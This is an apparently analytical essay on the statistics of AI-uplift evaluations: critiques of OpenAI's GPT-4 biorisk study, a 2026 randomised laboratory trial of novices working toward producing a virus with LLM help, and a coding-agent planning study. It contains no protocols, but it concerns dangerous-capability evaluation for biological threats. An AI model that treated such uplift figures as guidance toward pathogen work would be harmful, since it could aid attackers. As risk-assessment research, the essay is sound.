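One of Marcus's objections was to the Bonferroni correction, which he described as a guard against "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher tries many unrelated hypotheses and reports whichever one works. This study's question was obvious from the start: whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. He proposed combining all the accuracy scores and running a single t-test. OpenAI had conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, with no need to adjust for multiple comparisons.

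Marcus also argued from the direction of the effects. He quoted an acquaintance with statistical expertise, who expected a combined analysis to show a "massively significant" effect because nine of the ten accuracy comparisons pointed the same way. Marcus then looked at the experts who scored at least 8. The effect was in the predicted direction on all five tasks, and he compared this to five coins all landing on a chosen side, which happens one time in 32. He wrote, "Even by that crude measure, the result is significant."

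Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the correction was the critics' main objection and that the results would have been statistically significant without it. OpenAI's footnote supports the claim about significance only for total accuracy. In an appendix, OpenAI counted the tasks on which each participant reached the threshold and compared the groups' counts. With the threshold at 7 or 8, experts with GPT-4 had higher counts than experts without it, and the effect sizes were moderately large, but the difference was not significant.

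Marcus's five-coin summary of the threshold data suggested a significant result, but a combined test of the same data was not significant.

### One question, one test

Marcus was right that one question decided in advance calls for one test. He proposed averaging each participant's five accuracy scores, then comparing the 25 averages in one group with the 25 in the other. Each person contributes one number, so the test also satisfies Cochrane's rule of one result per independent unit.

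Averaging each person's scores can greatly increase power. Suppose again that GPT-4 raises scores by half a standard deviation on every task, and that a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five scores removes some of the noise in each person's performance, and a single one-sided test on the averages detects the effect about 73% of the time. If OpenAI instead tested the five tasks separately and corrected for ten comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result would be just under half. With a correction for 50 comparisons, it would be about a quarter.

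If the model helps with only one task, separate tests are more likely than the combined test to detect the effect. An effect of a full standard deviation on one task, with none on the others, raises the five-task average by only a fifth as much. The combined test would detect it about 23% of the time, while a test on the affected task, corrected for ten comparisons, would detect it about 80% of the time. Marcus's test is therefore better for judging whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate overall, and OpenAI's separate tests are better for identifying which stages it helps with.

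The claim that accuracy was the obvious question also has a weakness. OpenAI lists five metrics and does not name one as primary. If it had found no difference in accuracy but a large one in completeness or speed, critics could have called completeness or speed the obvious question instead. Five metrics and two cohorts give ten possible totals, and correcting for ten tests would again set the threshold at 0.005. Marcus's own recommendation deals with this problem. He called for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which the researchers commit to publicly before they collect the data. A larger randomised trial in 2026 later studied the question in a laboratory.

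OpenAI's footnote omits the p-value and does not specify whether it refers to experts, students or both. It probably does not refer to students alone. With 25 people per group, the students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant in a one-sided test only if the standard deviation of participants' average scores were below about 0.53 points, which is very little on a ten-point scale. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would be significant with any standard deviation below about 1.9 points.

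If the footnote refers to the experts, it also allows a rough confidence interval. Significance at the one-sided 0.05 level implies a standard error of at most about 0.52 points, so the upper end of the 95% interval is at most about 1.9 points, roughly twice the observed gain. Whether a gain of that size still counts as "mild" depends on how much a point of accuracy would help someone planning an attack, and OpenAI acknowledges that nobody has established this.

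The footnote and the appendix may differ because reducing a score to pass or fail throws away information, as Marcus himself pointed out. If scores are normally distributed and only one person in ten passes, comparing pass rates retains about a third of the information in the scores, which is like discarding two thirds of the participants. A real gain in accuracy could therefore be significant in the full scores but not in the pass counts, though a chance difference between the groups could produce the same pattern.

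### Why five tasks are not five coins

The coin-flip calculation assumes that results on the tasks are independent. In OpenAI's study, one group of 25 experts used GPT-4 on all five tasks, and another 25 did all five without it. If random assignment put more of the skilled virologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on all five tasks even if GPT-4 were useless.

A simple model shows how strong this dependence is. Write the score of person $i$ on task $j$ as

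$$X_{ij} = a_i + e_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the person's general ability, with variance $\sigma_a^2$, and $e_{ij}$ is everything particular to that person on that task, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. (The average difficulty of each task affects both groups equally and cancels out.) With $n$ people in each group, the difference between the groups on a task has variance $2(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2)/n$ if GPT-4 has no effect. The differences on two tasks share the part that comes from ability, so their covariance is $2\sigma_a^2/n$. The correlation between them is therefore

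$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

which is also the correlation between one person's scores on two tasks.

The number of participants cancels out of this formula because a larger study shrinks one group's chance advantage and the rest of the noise in the same proportion. If there is no real effect, five plus signs are as likely with 2,500 people per group as with 25.

Correlation between the tests strengthens Marcus's argument against the Bonferroni correction but weakens his coin-flip argument. When tests are correlated, the correction remains valid but is stricter than necessary. For example, ten perfectly correlated tests amount to one test, yet the correction would apply a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05. The coin-flip calculation becomes too lenient because it treats repeated appearances of one chance difference as separate pieces of evidence.

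### The chance of a clean sweep

When the correlation is exactly one half, the chance that all the signs agree by luck has a simple formula. Let $D_1, \dots, D_K$ be the estimated differences in $K$ conditions. Suppose they are jointly normal with mean zero (no real effect) and each pair has a correlation of 1/2.

1. Take $K+1$ independent standard normal variables, $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_K$, and form the differences $Z_j - Z_0$ for $j = 1, \dots, K$.
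2. Each difference has variance 2. Any two of them share only $Z_0$, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/2.
3. Jointly normal variables with mean zero are fully described by their variances and correlations, and rescaling a variable by a positive number does not change its sign. The signs of $D_1, \dots, D_K$ therefore behave exactly like the signs of these differences.
4. All the differences are positive exactly when $Z_0$ is the smallest of the $K+1$ variables.
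5. The variables are independent and identically distributed, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. Hence

$$P(\text{all } K \text{ positive}) = \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

For five tasks, the probability that every sign is plus is 1/6, compared with 1/32 for five independent coins. For ten it is 1/11, compared with 1/1024. Iyengar (2021), in *On the Exceedances of Exchangeable Random Variables*, shows more generally that every count of plus signs from 0 to $K$ has the same probability, $1/(K+1)$, so with this much correlation and no effect, all plus signs are as likely as an even split. This is because the count equals the number of other variables that exceed $Z_0$, and $Z_0$ is equally likely to take any rank.

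For other correlations, Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, cite a formula from Steck:

$$P(\text{all } K \text{ positive}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(Z\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^{K}\right],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all values of $Z$. In OpenAI's study, $Z$ represents the lucky or unlucky split of ability between the groups. Given that split, the tasks are independent coins again, but all with the same bias. When $\rho = 1/2$ the square root is 1, and $\Phi(Z)$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of its $K$th power is then $1/(K+1)$, as before.

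The table gives the one-sided probabilities if there is no effect. The third column is for Marcus's count of nine out of ten, which combines the experts' five tasks with the students' five. The two cohorts contain different people, so only tasks within the same cohort are correlated.

| Correlation between tasks | Five of five, one cohort | At least nine of ten, two cohorts of five tasks | Ten of ten, one cohort |
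|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent coins) | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| 0.8 | 0.291 | 0.152 | 0.230 |

The entry of 0.083 is exactly 1/12. With a correlation of one half, each cohort is equally likely to have anywhere from zero to five plus signs. That makes 36 equally likely combinations, and three of them have nine or more plus signs in total. Nine plus signs out of ten is therefore some evidence of an effect, but it does not imply that a combined test would be "massively significant".

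Even a weak correlation of about 0.1 raises the chance of five positive results out of five to 0.05. Iyengar shows that above a correlation of one half, all plus and all minus become the two most likely results. Adding tasks also helps much less than it would if they were independent. Each additional independent task halves the chance that all results are positive, but with a correlation of one half, a researcher must roughly double the number of tasks to halve it. She would need 19 tasks, all positive, for a one-sided p-value of 0.05, compared with five if the tasks were independent. Pinasco and colleagues show that for large $K$ the probability falls roughly as $K^{1-1/\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so it falls more slowly at higher correlations.

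OpenAI did not report the correlation between a participant's scores on different tasks. It may have been modest, because OpenAI deliberately based the tasks on different processes and biological agents. The scoring rule probably lowered it too. As Walsh points out, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, however good, so a knowledgeable participant could score poorly on a task because of one early mistake.

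The normal model also fits Marcus's five out of five less well than it fits the average scores, because his count is based on passes and fails. Suppose the underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5 and one expert in ten passes each task. The pass-or-fail results then have a correlation of only about 0.25, and the two groups tie on almost a fifth of tasks. Under these assumptions, the chance of five strict improvements by luck is about 0.05, roughly five times the 0.01 expected if the tasks were independent. The ties lower this chance, which brings it fairly close to Marcus's 1 in 32.

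A researcher who has the individual scores doesn't need to guess the correlation between tasks. She can shuffle the 50 experts into two groups of 25, keeping each person's five scores together, and check whether all five tasks favour the group labelled "GPT-4". After thousands of shuffles, the share in which all five do estimates the probability of getting that result by chance. This *permutation test* preserves the dependence between tasks, as well as the ties. The t-test on participants' averages also accounts for the dependence, because people who are good at every task spread out the averages, which increases the standard error.

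A smaller problem with Marcus's calculation is selection. He applied the coin-flip argument to the experts, the cohort in which every task agreed. If the same result in the other cohort would have impressed him as much, the chance of seeing it in at least one cohort by chance is about 6% with independent tasks and 31% with a correlation of one half between tasks. He could reply that the experts were the natural group to examine, because only they had the version of GPT-4 without refusals.

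No test on the signs or the averages can rule out a systematic error. OpenAI noticed that answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and more detailed. It suggested that people using only the internet might not write down everything they found, which could explain the gain in completeness. This difference in detail could also have favoured GPT-4 on accuracy in every task, since the graders gave credit for steps that appeared in the answer.

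### One baseline for many conditions

Most AI evaluations have no human participants, but many have the same correlation for a different reason. Suppose a developer runs a model 40 times with its usual instructions and 40 times with each of five alternatives, then compares every alternative with the same baseline runs. If those runs happen to score badly, all five alternatives will look like improvements.

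The derivation applies here, with $Z_0$ as the baseline's chance error and $Z_1$ to $Z_5$ as those of the five alternatives. If the instructions make no difference, all five alternatives beat the baseline whenever the baseline's chance error is the least favorable of the six, which happens one time in six.

A larger baseline reduces the problem. Let each of the $K$ conditions have $n$ runs and the baseline have $mn$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single run. Each difference then has variance

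$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn},$$

and any two differences share the baseline's part, $\sigma^2/(mn)$. Dividing the shared part by the total gives

$$\rho = \frac{1/m}{1 + 1/m} = \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

If the baseline group is the same size as each condition's group, $m = 1$ and the correlation is 1/2. A baseline group four times as large lowers the correlation to 1/5, and the chance of all five conditions beating the baseline falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 13. This is still more than twice the 1 in 32 chance for five independent coin flips.

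Medical statisticians have long dealt with this problem in trials that compare several drugs with one control group. Bennett and Mander (2020), in *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, give the general correlation, due to Dunnett, for conditions of sizes $n_i$ and $n_j$ and a control group of size $n_0$:

$$\rho_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{n_i}{n_i+n_0}\cdot\frac{n_j}{n_j+n_0}}.$$

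Setting $n_i = n_j = n$ and $n_0 = mn$ gives $1/(m+1)$ again. Dunnett's test uses this correlation to set one threshold for all the comparisons. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of any false alarm to the chosen level, but it is no stricter than necessary.

The developer could also make the comparisons independent by running a fresh baseline for each alternative, but this would waste runs. Five separate baselines of 40 use 200 runs, and putting all 200 into one shared baseline would make the standard error of each comparison about 23% smaller. She would do better to share the baseline and use an analysis that allows for the correlation this creates. Bennett and Mander cite Dunnett's result that the best size for the control group is $\sqrt{K}$ times the size of each of the $K$ other groups, or a little over twice as large when there are five.

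Averaging the five differences does not remove the baseline's error. The average has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$, and only the first term shrinks as she adds alternatives. If the baseline is the same size as each alternative, even an unlimited number of alternatives would leave the standard error of the average at about 71% of that of a single comparison.

### When a missed effect costs more than a false alarm

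OpenAI had its own reservations about significance tests. It argued that modern statistical methods mostly aim to prevent false positives, whereas in evaluations of model risk a false negative could be much more harmful. If an evaluation misses a real danger, a developer might release a dangerous model, but a false alarm might only cause a delay. Marcus similarly wrote that helping even one malicious expert to create a deadly pathogen would do huge harm.

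This argument is sound as a reason to act on weaker evidence. Suppose that missing a real effect costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$. If $p$ is the probability that the effect is real, given the data and everything else the developer knows, raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should raise the alarm whenever $p$ exceeds 10%. A conventional significance threshold does not depend on how bad each error is.

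The argument also counts against OpenAI's own analysis, because the Bonferroni correction reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A statistics page from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, reproduces a warning that applying the correction to a sample that is already too small amounts to caring only about false positives. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects, and the correction it applied made even those harder to detect.

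The coin-flip argument still fails when one kind of error is worse than the other. That difference affects how strong the evidence must be before someone acts, but the chance of five plus signs without any effect depends only on how the data arose. If that chance is one in six, a cautious developer may decide that the evidence is strong enough to act on, but she should not say the chance is one in 32.

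A developer who wants to be more cautious can choose a more lenient threshold for the combined test. In the earlier example, where GPT-4 raised every score by half a standard deviation and the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the test would miss the effect 27% of the time at a one-sided threshold of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.20, it would miss the effect only 8% of the time but would raise a false alarm for one harmless model in five. The rule "raise the alarm if all five tasks improve" performs nearly as well as the combined test in this example. It detects the effect about 87% of the time, compared with about 90% for the combined test at the same false-alarm rate of one in six. But a developer who relies on the coin calculation will think the rule's false-alarm rate is one in 32.

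How lenient the threshold should be depends on what follows an alarm. A false alarm does much more harm if it leads to a permanent ban on a useful model than if it leads to a second study. A second study still carries some risk, and OpenAI deliberately kept the number of participants low because each new study exposes more people to dangerous information. It would have to weigh that risk against the risk of missing a real effect, preferably before seeing any results. OpenAI's footnote does refer to the experts, and if the company had committed in advance to a single test of their total accuracy at the 0.20 level, the result would have set off the alarm.

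## The 2026 laboratory trial, where 21 of 22 steps agreed

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices spent eight weeks working in a real laboratory, whereas OpenAI's participants only wrote about laboratory work. The effect had the same direction in 21 of 22 steps. If the steps were independent, that count would be overwhelming evidence that language models helped. The researchers also fitted a formal model to the results, which gives odds of about six to one that language models helped.

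### What the trial measured

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Participants received only safety training, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

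The *primary endpoint*, the result the researchers had committed in advance to judge the trial by, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The *risk ratio* in the table is the success rate with models divided by the success rate without them, so values above 1 favour the models.

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided P |
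|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

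The group with models did slightly worse on the primary endpoint, but two more successes in that group would have reversed the result. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is a product of three probabilities, so very few people manage it and one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

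Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from reporting a start to final success, and counted how many people in each group reached each step. The share was larger in the group with models for every step except the final step of molecular cloning, or 21 of the 22.

### Why the 22 steps are not 22 coins

A sign test that treats the steps as independent gives a one-sided p-value of

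$$\frac{22+1}{2^{22}} = \frac{23}{4{,}194{,}304} \approx 0.000005,$$

or about one in 180,000. For the five tasks, four of which favoured the models, the same test gives $(5+1)/2^5$, or 0.19. The same people produced both results, yet the p-values differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

The p-value for the steps also depends on how finely the researchers divide the work. Active Site reports that the group with models did better at 16 of 17 steps, probably because it counted only the core tasks, which have five, seven and five steps. Sixteen of 17 gives a p-value of 0.00014, about 25 times larger than the p-value for 21 of 22. Without observing anyone new, a researcher could make the p-value almost as small as she liked by dividing the protocol into finer steps.

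This happens because the steps are cumulative, so nobody can reach step 4 of a task without passing step 3. If a few more people in one group happen to start a task, and both groups then drop out at the same rate, that group will be ahead at every later step too. The one early advantage then adds five or seven plus signs to the count.

The strength of this dependence follows from the definition. Let $p_j$ be the share of people who reach an earlier step and $p_k$ the share who reach a later one. Everyone who reaches the later step has also reached the earlier one, so the covariance between the two pass-or-fail results is $p_k - p_jp_k$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

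$$\rho_{jk} = \sqrt{\frac{p_k/(1-p_k)}{p_j/(1-p_j)}},$$

the square root of the ratio of the odds. In cell culture, 107 of the 153 participants passed an intermediate milestone and 95 succeeded, so the correlation is about 0.84. If the models have no effect, the differences between the groups at those two steps have the same correlation.

With no effect, the lead within a task behaves like a random walk, which tends to stay on one side of zero for long stretches. Suppose that 50%, 44%, 38%, 29% and 17% of people reach the five steps of a task. The odds of reaching them are then 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Working back from the last step, each step adds an equal amount of independent noise to the lead, after a rescaling that does not change its sign. For a walk of $K$ such steps, a standard result gives

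$$P(\text{all } K \text{ positive}) = \binom{2K}{K}\Big/4^K.$$

For five steps this is 252/1024, or about one in four, compared with one in 32 for independent coin flips. If all four tasks had evenly spaced odds like these and were independent of each other, one group would lead at 21 or more of the 22 steps by luck about 1% of the time. That is nearly 2,000 times the probability given by the sign test, and the true figure is probably higher because the same people attempted all four tasks.

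The tasks are also directly linked, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. The group with models produced the virus at 1.54 times the rate of the group without them, but it also succeeded at cell culture at 1.25 times the rate. Among participants who succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 with models and 9 of 42 without them went on to produce the virus, a ratio of 1.23. About half of the apparent advantage in virus production (on a logarithmic scale) therefore comes from the difference in cell culture.

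A real effect would also repeat across steps. If models helped people only to get started, the group with models would still tend to lead at every later step, so 21 plus signs are not evidence of help at 21 steps. One way to look for later help is to compare only the people who reached each task's milestone. In cell culture, 91% of those with models then succeeded, compared with 86% of those without. But in molecular cloning, 55% succeeded with models and 78% without, and in RNA quantification, 57% with and 71% without. These percentages are based on few people, and they do not show that models were harmful late in a task. The people who reached a milestone are no longer randomised groups, and the models may have helped weaker participants get that far.

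The count also depends on how the researchers define each step. In virus production, the milestone that Hong and colleagues had registered in advance slightly favoured the group without models (13.2% against 13.0%). The corresponding step among the 22 used a more lenient threshold, and the group with models did better on it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined another step, choosing the correct materials for cloning. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as passing it. But many of them had requested other items along with the correct ones, and according to notebooks, only 33 had used the correct ones in their last attempt. The recount covers only the group with models, so it doesn't show which group would lead under the stricter definition.

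### How the hierarchical model works

Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks with a *hierarchical model*, one that estimates each task's effect and also how much effects vary from task to task. For person $i$ on task $j$, a simple version of such a model is

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \alpha_j + u_i + \beta_j x_i,$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of success and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The model is built up as follows:

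1. Each task has its own difficulty, $\alpha_j$. Micropipetting, at which about 80% of people succeeded, has a much higher value than RNA quantification.
2. Each person has a skill level, $u_i$, that applies to all five tasks. Someone who is good with her hands may succeed at several tasks, and the model attributes this to one capable person instead of treating each success as separate evidence about the language models.
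3. Each task has its own effect, $\beta_j$, which counts only for people with access to models ($x_i = 1$ for them and 0 for everyone else).
4. The task effects come from a common normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The data determine both, together with a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the results. Hong and colleagues used weak priors that only discourage extreme values.
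5. Fitting the model gives a *posterior distribution*, which shows how probable each value is given the data, the priors and the model's assumptions. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of that probability.

The fourth step produces *partial pooling*. If $\tau$ were zero, every task would have the same effect and the model would pool the tasks completely. If $\tau$ were enormous, each task would stand alone. In between, each estimate moves toward the average, and noisier estimates move further. If task $j$ has an estimated effect $\hat\beta_j$ with standard error $s_j$, and $\mu$ and $\tau$ are known, the partially pooled estimate is

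$$\tilde\beta_j = w_j\hat\beta_j + (1-w_j)\mu, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_j^2}.$$

This rough illustration uses the trial's counts, leaves out individual skill and assumes that $\tau$ is 0.3. The average odds ratio over the five tasks, weighted by precision, is about 1.40.

| Task | Odds ratio alone | Weight on own data | Odds ratio after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.79 | 44% | 1.56 |
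| Molecular cloning | 0.82 | 33% | 1.18 |
| RNA quantification | 1.65 | 20% | 1.45 |

The estimated effect for molecular cloning changes direction. This is reasonable because the cloning data alone are weak evidence of harm, and the five odds ratios differ by no more than chance would produce if the true effect were the same in every task. The result does assume that the tasks are similar enough to inform each other, so someone with a specific reason to think models are bad at cloning should be less willing to accept it. Hong and colleagues found such a reason in the transcripts, where the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for this task.

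The researchers also fitted an *ordinal model* to people's progress through the steps. For each task, it uses the furthest step each person reached to estimate how much access to an AI model multiplies the odds of getting past any given point. Using one number per person avoids counting an early advantage several times. The ordinal model assumes the same multiplier at every step, which is doubtful for cloning, where the group with AI models was ahead at the milestone but behind at the end.

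### What pooling added to the direction

| Analysis | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Evidence that models helped |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test on 22 steps | None | p = 0.000005 (invalid) |
| Sign test on five tasks | None | p = 0.19 |
| Primary endpoint alone | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | p = 0.759 |
| Hierarchical model, all three core tasks | Risk ratio 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 77.8% probability |
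| Hierarchical model, a "typical" task | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 85.5% probability |
| Ordinal models, progress in each of four tasks | Odds ratio above 1 | 81% to 96% probability |

A p-value is calculated assuming that AI models have no effect, while the hierarchical model's 85.5% is the probability of a positive effect given the data and its assumptions, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the count of steps was clearly misleading. The hierarchical model leaves a 14.5% probability that AI models do not help on a typical task, and the sign test on the five tasks gives similarly weak evidence. That test also assumes independence. If the differences between groups on any two tasks had a correlation of one half, as in the earlier calculation for OpenAI's study, the test's p-value would be 1/3.

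The ordinal results are more favourable to the models than the hierarchical ones, probably because they measure something different. Models may have helped people begin and make progress without helping many more of them finish. Participants knew which group they were in and self-reported when they had started a task, so the first step in each task is the easiest to bias. The four probabilities describe the same 153 people, so they should not be multiplied together as though they came from separate trials.

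Pooling was most useful for limiting how large the effect could plausibly be. A count of four out of five, or 21 out of 22, would be equally consistent with AI models raising success by 5% or making it five times as likely. In the hierarchical model, the upper end of the interval for a typical task is a 2.62-fold increase. This is more informative for someone deciding how urgently to restrict an AI model than knowing that the effect is probably positive.

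The primary endpoint's own interval also happens to end at 2.62, so a researcher could have obtained an upper limit without pooling. For completing the core tasks, pooling lowered the upper end only from 2.62 to 2.35, but it raised the lower end from 0.24 to 0.69. The pooled interval is about half as wide on a logarithmic scale. Narrowing it that much without pooling would have taken nearly four times as many participants. This gain depends on the model's assumptions and, to some extent, on its priors.

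The upper limit is also less reassuring than it first appears, because the pooled interval does not rule out the ratio that forecasters predicted. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict the trial's result. Their median forecasts for completing the core tasks were 12% without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. The trial does rule out the 15-percentage-point gain that these forecasts implied, because the primary endpoint's interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. Success without models was rarer than the forecasters expected, so the same ratio would mean a much smaller gain.

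The largest possible risk ratio depends on how hard the task is, so a ratio for a "typical" task is hard to interpret. In micropipetting, 78% of participants succeeded without AI models, so even a perfect success rate would give a ratio of only 1.29. The statistical model partly avoids this problem by working with odds. If access to an AI model multiplies the odds of success by 1.4, the risk ratio is about 1.07 for micropipetting and 1.36 for RNA quantification. The 1.42 figure therefore describes a hypothetical new task like those in the trial, and would be too high for an easy one.

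### A model chosen afterwards

Hong and colleagues ran the pooled analysis *post hoc* to make up for the low completion rates. They had registered the primary endpoint before the trial, and the detailed analysis plan before they learned which participants were in which group. The primary result is therefore a stronger test than the pooled result, which is better read as an estimate.

Hong and colleagues fitted four models, with and without individual skill and with and without partial pooling. They chose between them by cross-validation, which scores each model on how well it predicts results left out of the fitting, not on how large an effect it finds. Including individual skill improved the score by about 54 points, and partial pooling by only about two.

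The large improvement shows that the same people tended to succeed on several tasks, which is further evidence against treating the tasks as independent. The small improvement gave little reason to prefer partial pooling to separate task effects. Hong and colleagues report that the pooled estimate was broadly similar under all four statistical models, but the estimates for individual tasks were not. The overall result is therefore more reliable than any claim about which task the AI models helped with. As described, none of the four statistical models has a term for the rule that people had to finish cell culture before starting virus production, and this is the main weakness they share.

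Cell culture has the strongest evidence of any single task. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). In the full trial, P was 0.059. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks because they said each reflects a distinct skill. Neither result would be significant with the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used.

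The paper concludes that models from mid-2025 did not make novices much more likely to finish complex laboratory work, but that access to them came with a modest benefit. "Modest" fairly describes the pooled estimate, but the interval also includes a 26% reduction in success, so the benefit is likely but not established. The claim that the models did not make success much more likely also needs qualifying, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. Active Site is more careful, expressing some confidence that there was no large effect and saying that a larger sample would be needed to measure the effect precisely.

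### Whether newer models would give the same direction

No repeat of the trial with newer models appears to be public yet. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. They found that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and suggested that a new trial could find a larger benefit. That is reasonable, but better advice does not guarantee more success in the laboratory. In the 2025 trial, for example, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

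After they learned the results, the forecasters expected only a small change. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a proposal by one of the trial's co-authors to run such trials about every six months. If the designs were similar enough, researchers could combine the trials in the same kind of hierarchical model. Agreement between trials with different participants would be much stronger evidence than agreement between 22 steps in one trial.

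## Three agent experiments that were not pooled

In the laboratory trial, the steps agreed in direction largely because the same people attempted all of them. The argument from direction is stronger in a 2026 study of coding agents, because its three experiments used separately chosen tasks and each was precise enough to be convincing on its own. The researchers did not pool the experiments and drew a conclusion only about direction. That conclusion is well supported, although a standard pooled analysis of the three estimates gives an interval that includes zero.

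### What the experiments measured

In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) studied whether AI agents do better if they plan before they start work. The agents repaired faults in open-source software, taken from a public collection of tasks called SWE-bench Verified, and a repair counted as a success only if it passed a fixed set of tests. In *direct execution*, the agent started the repair at once. In *information-constrained planning*, it first explored the code and wrote a plan, and it saw the description of the fault only when it began the repair. Zhang and colleagues chose this severe restriction to see what happens when one stage of a system lacks information that another stage has.

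Both workflows had a limit of 12,000 tokens (units of text, usually a few characters long) for the whole job. Planning used about half of the tokens in an average run. Agents that planned ran out of tokens in 46% of runs, compared with 2.5% for agents that executed the task directly.

The main experiment tested each workflow on 40 tasks, with two models and three attempts per model on each task, for 240 runs per workflow. Direct execution succeeded in 143 runs and planning in 87. The table shows this result beside those of two earlier experiments with the same token limit.

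| Experiment | Tasks | Effect of planning (percentage points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main panel | 40 | −23.3 | −30.4 to −15.4 | 0.00001 |
| Confirmation experiment | 33 | −6.8 | −11.1 to −2.8 | 0.004 |
| Independent pool | 23 | −24.8 | −37.2 to −14.5 | 0.0004 |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the intervals using the task as the unit of analysis. They repeatedly drew tasks at random from an experiment, keeping all of a task's runs together, and recorded how much the average effect varied.

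They gave two reasons for not pooling. The confirmation experiment used different tasks and an earlier version of the evaluation software, and either difference could explain its smaller effect. The independent pool had fewer than 30 tasks, so it counted as exploratory under their own rules. They wrote that "the relevant conclusion is directional". Planning without the description lowered success in all three samples, by amounts that they said "differ substantially".

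### How independent the experiments are

The chance errors in the three experiments are probably close to independent. Each experiment had its own direct-execution runs, so a chance error in one baseline could not have affected all three. Zhang and colleagues also screened tasks separately for each experiment, although the same task could still appear in more than one.

The experiments are much less independent in other ways. They all used the same two models, which the researchers accessed under the names deepseek-chat and glm-4.6. In the main panel, planning lowered success by 35.0 points with deepseek-chat and 11.7 with glm-4.6, so the average could be quite different with other models. For a claim about language models in general, the study has only two observations, however many tasks it includes. A provider can also change the model behind a name, so these two may not have stayed the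 same between experiments.

The choice of tasks could have introduced a systematic error. For the main panel, Zhang and colleagues had deepseek-chat attempt each of 160 candidate tasks three times by direct execution, and kept only the tasks it solved at least once. This removed 90 tasks, including any that an agent could solve only with a plan. If they screened the other two samples in a similar way, all three results would be biased against planning, and their agreement would not reveal it.

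### Three signs are weak evidence

Three matching signs give a one-sided p-value of 1/8 in a sign test, so they would be very weak evidence if each experiment had been as noisy as the six prompts in the first example.

The evidence comes from the precision of each experiment. The largest of the three p-values is 0.004, low enough to support the claim that the effect is real in all three. This holds even if the experiments are not independent, because if any one of them had no real effect, it would have only a small chance of producing a p-value that low.

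### Treating the experiments as a sample

Someone who plans to use a similar agent may want to know what effect to expect on other tasks. One approach is to treat the three estimates as a random sample of the results that experiments like these could produce:

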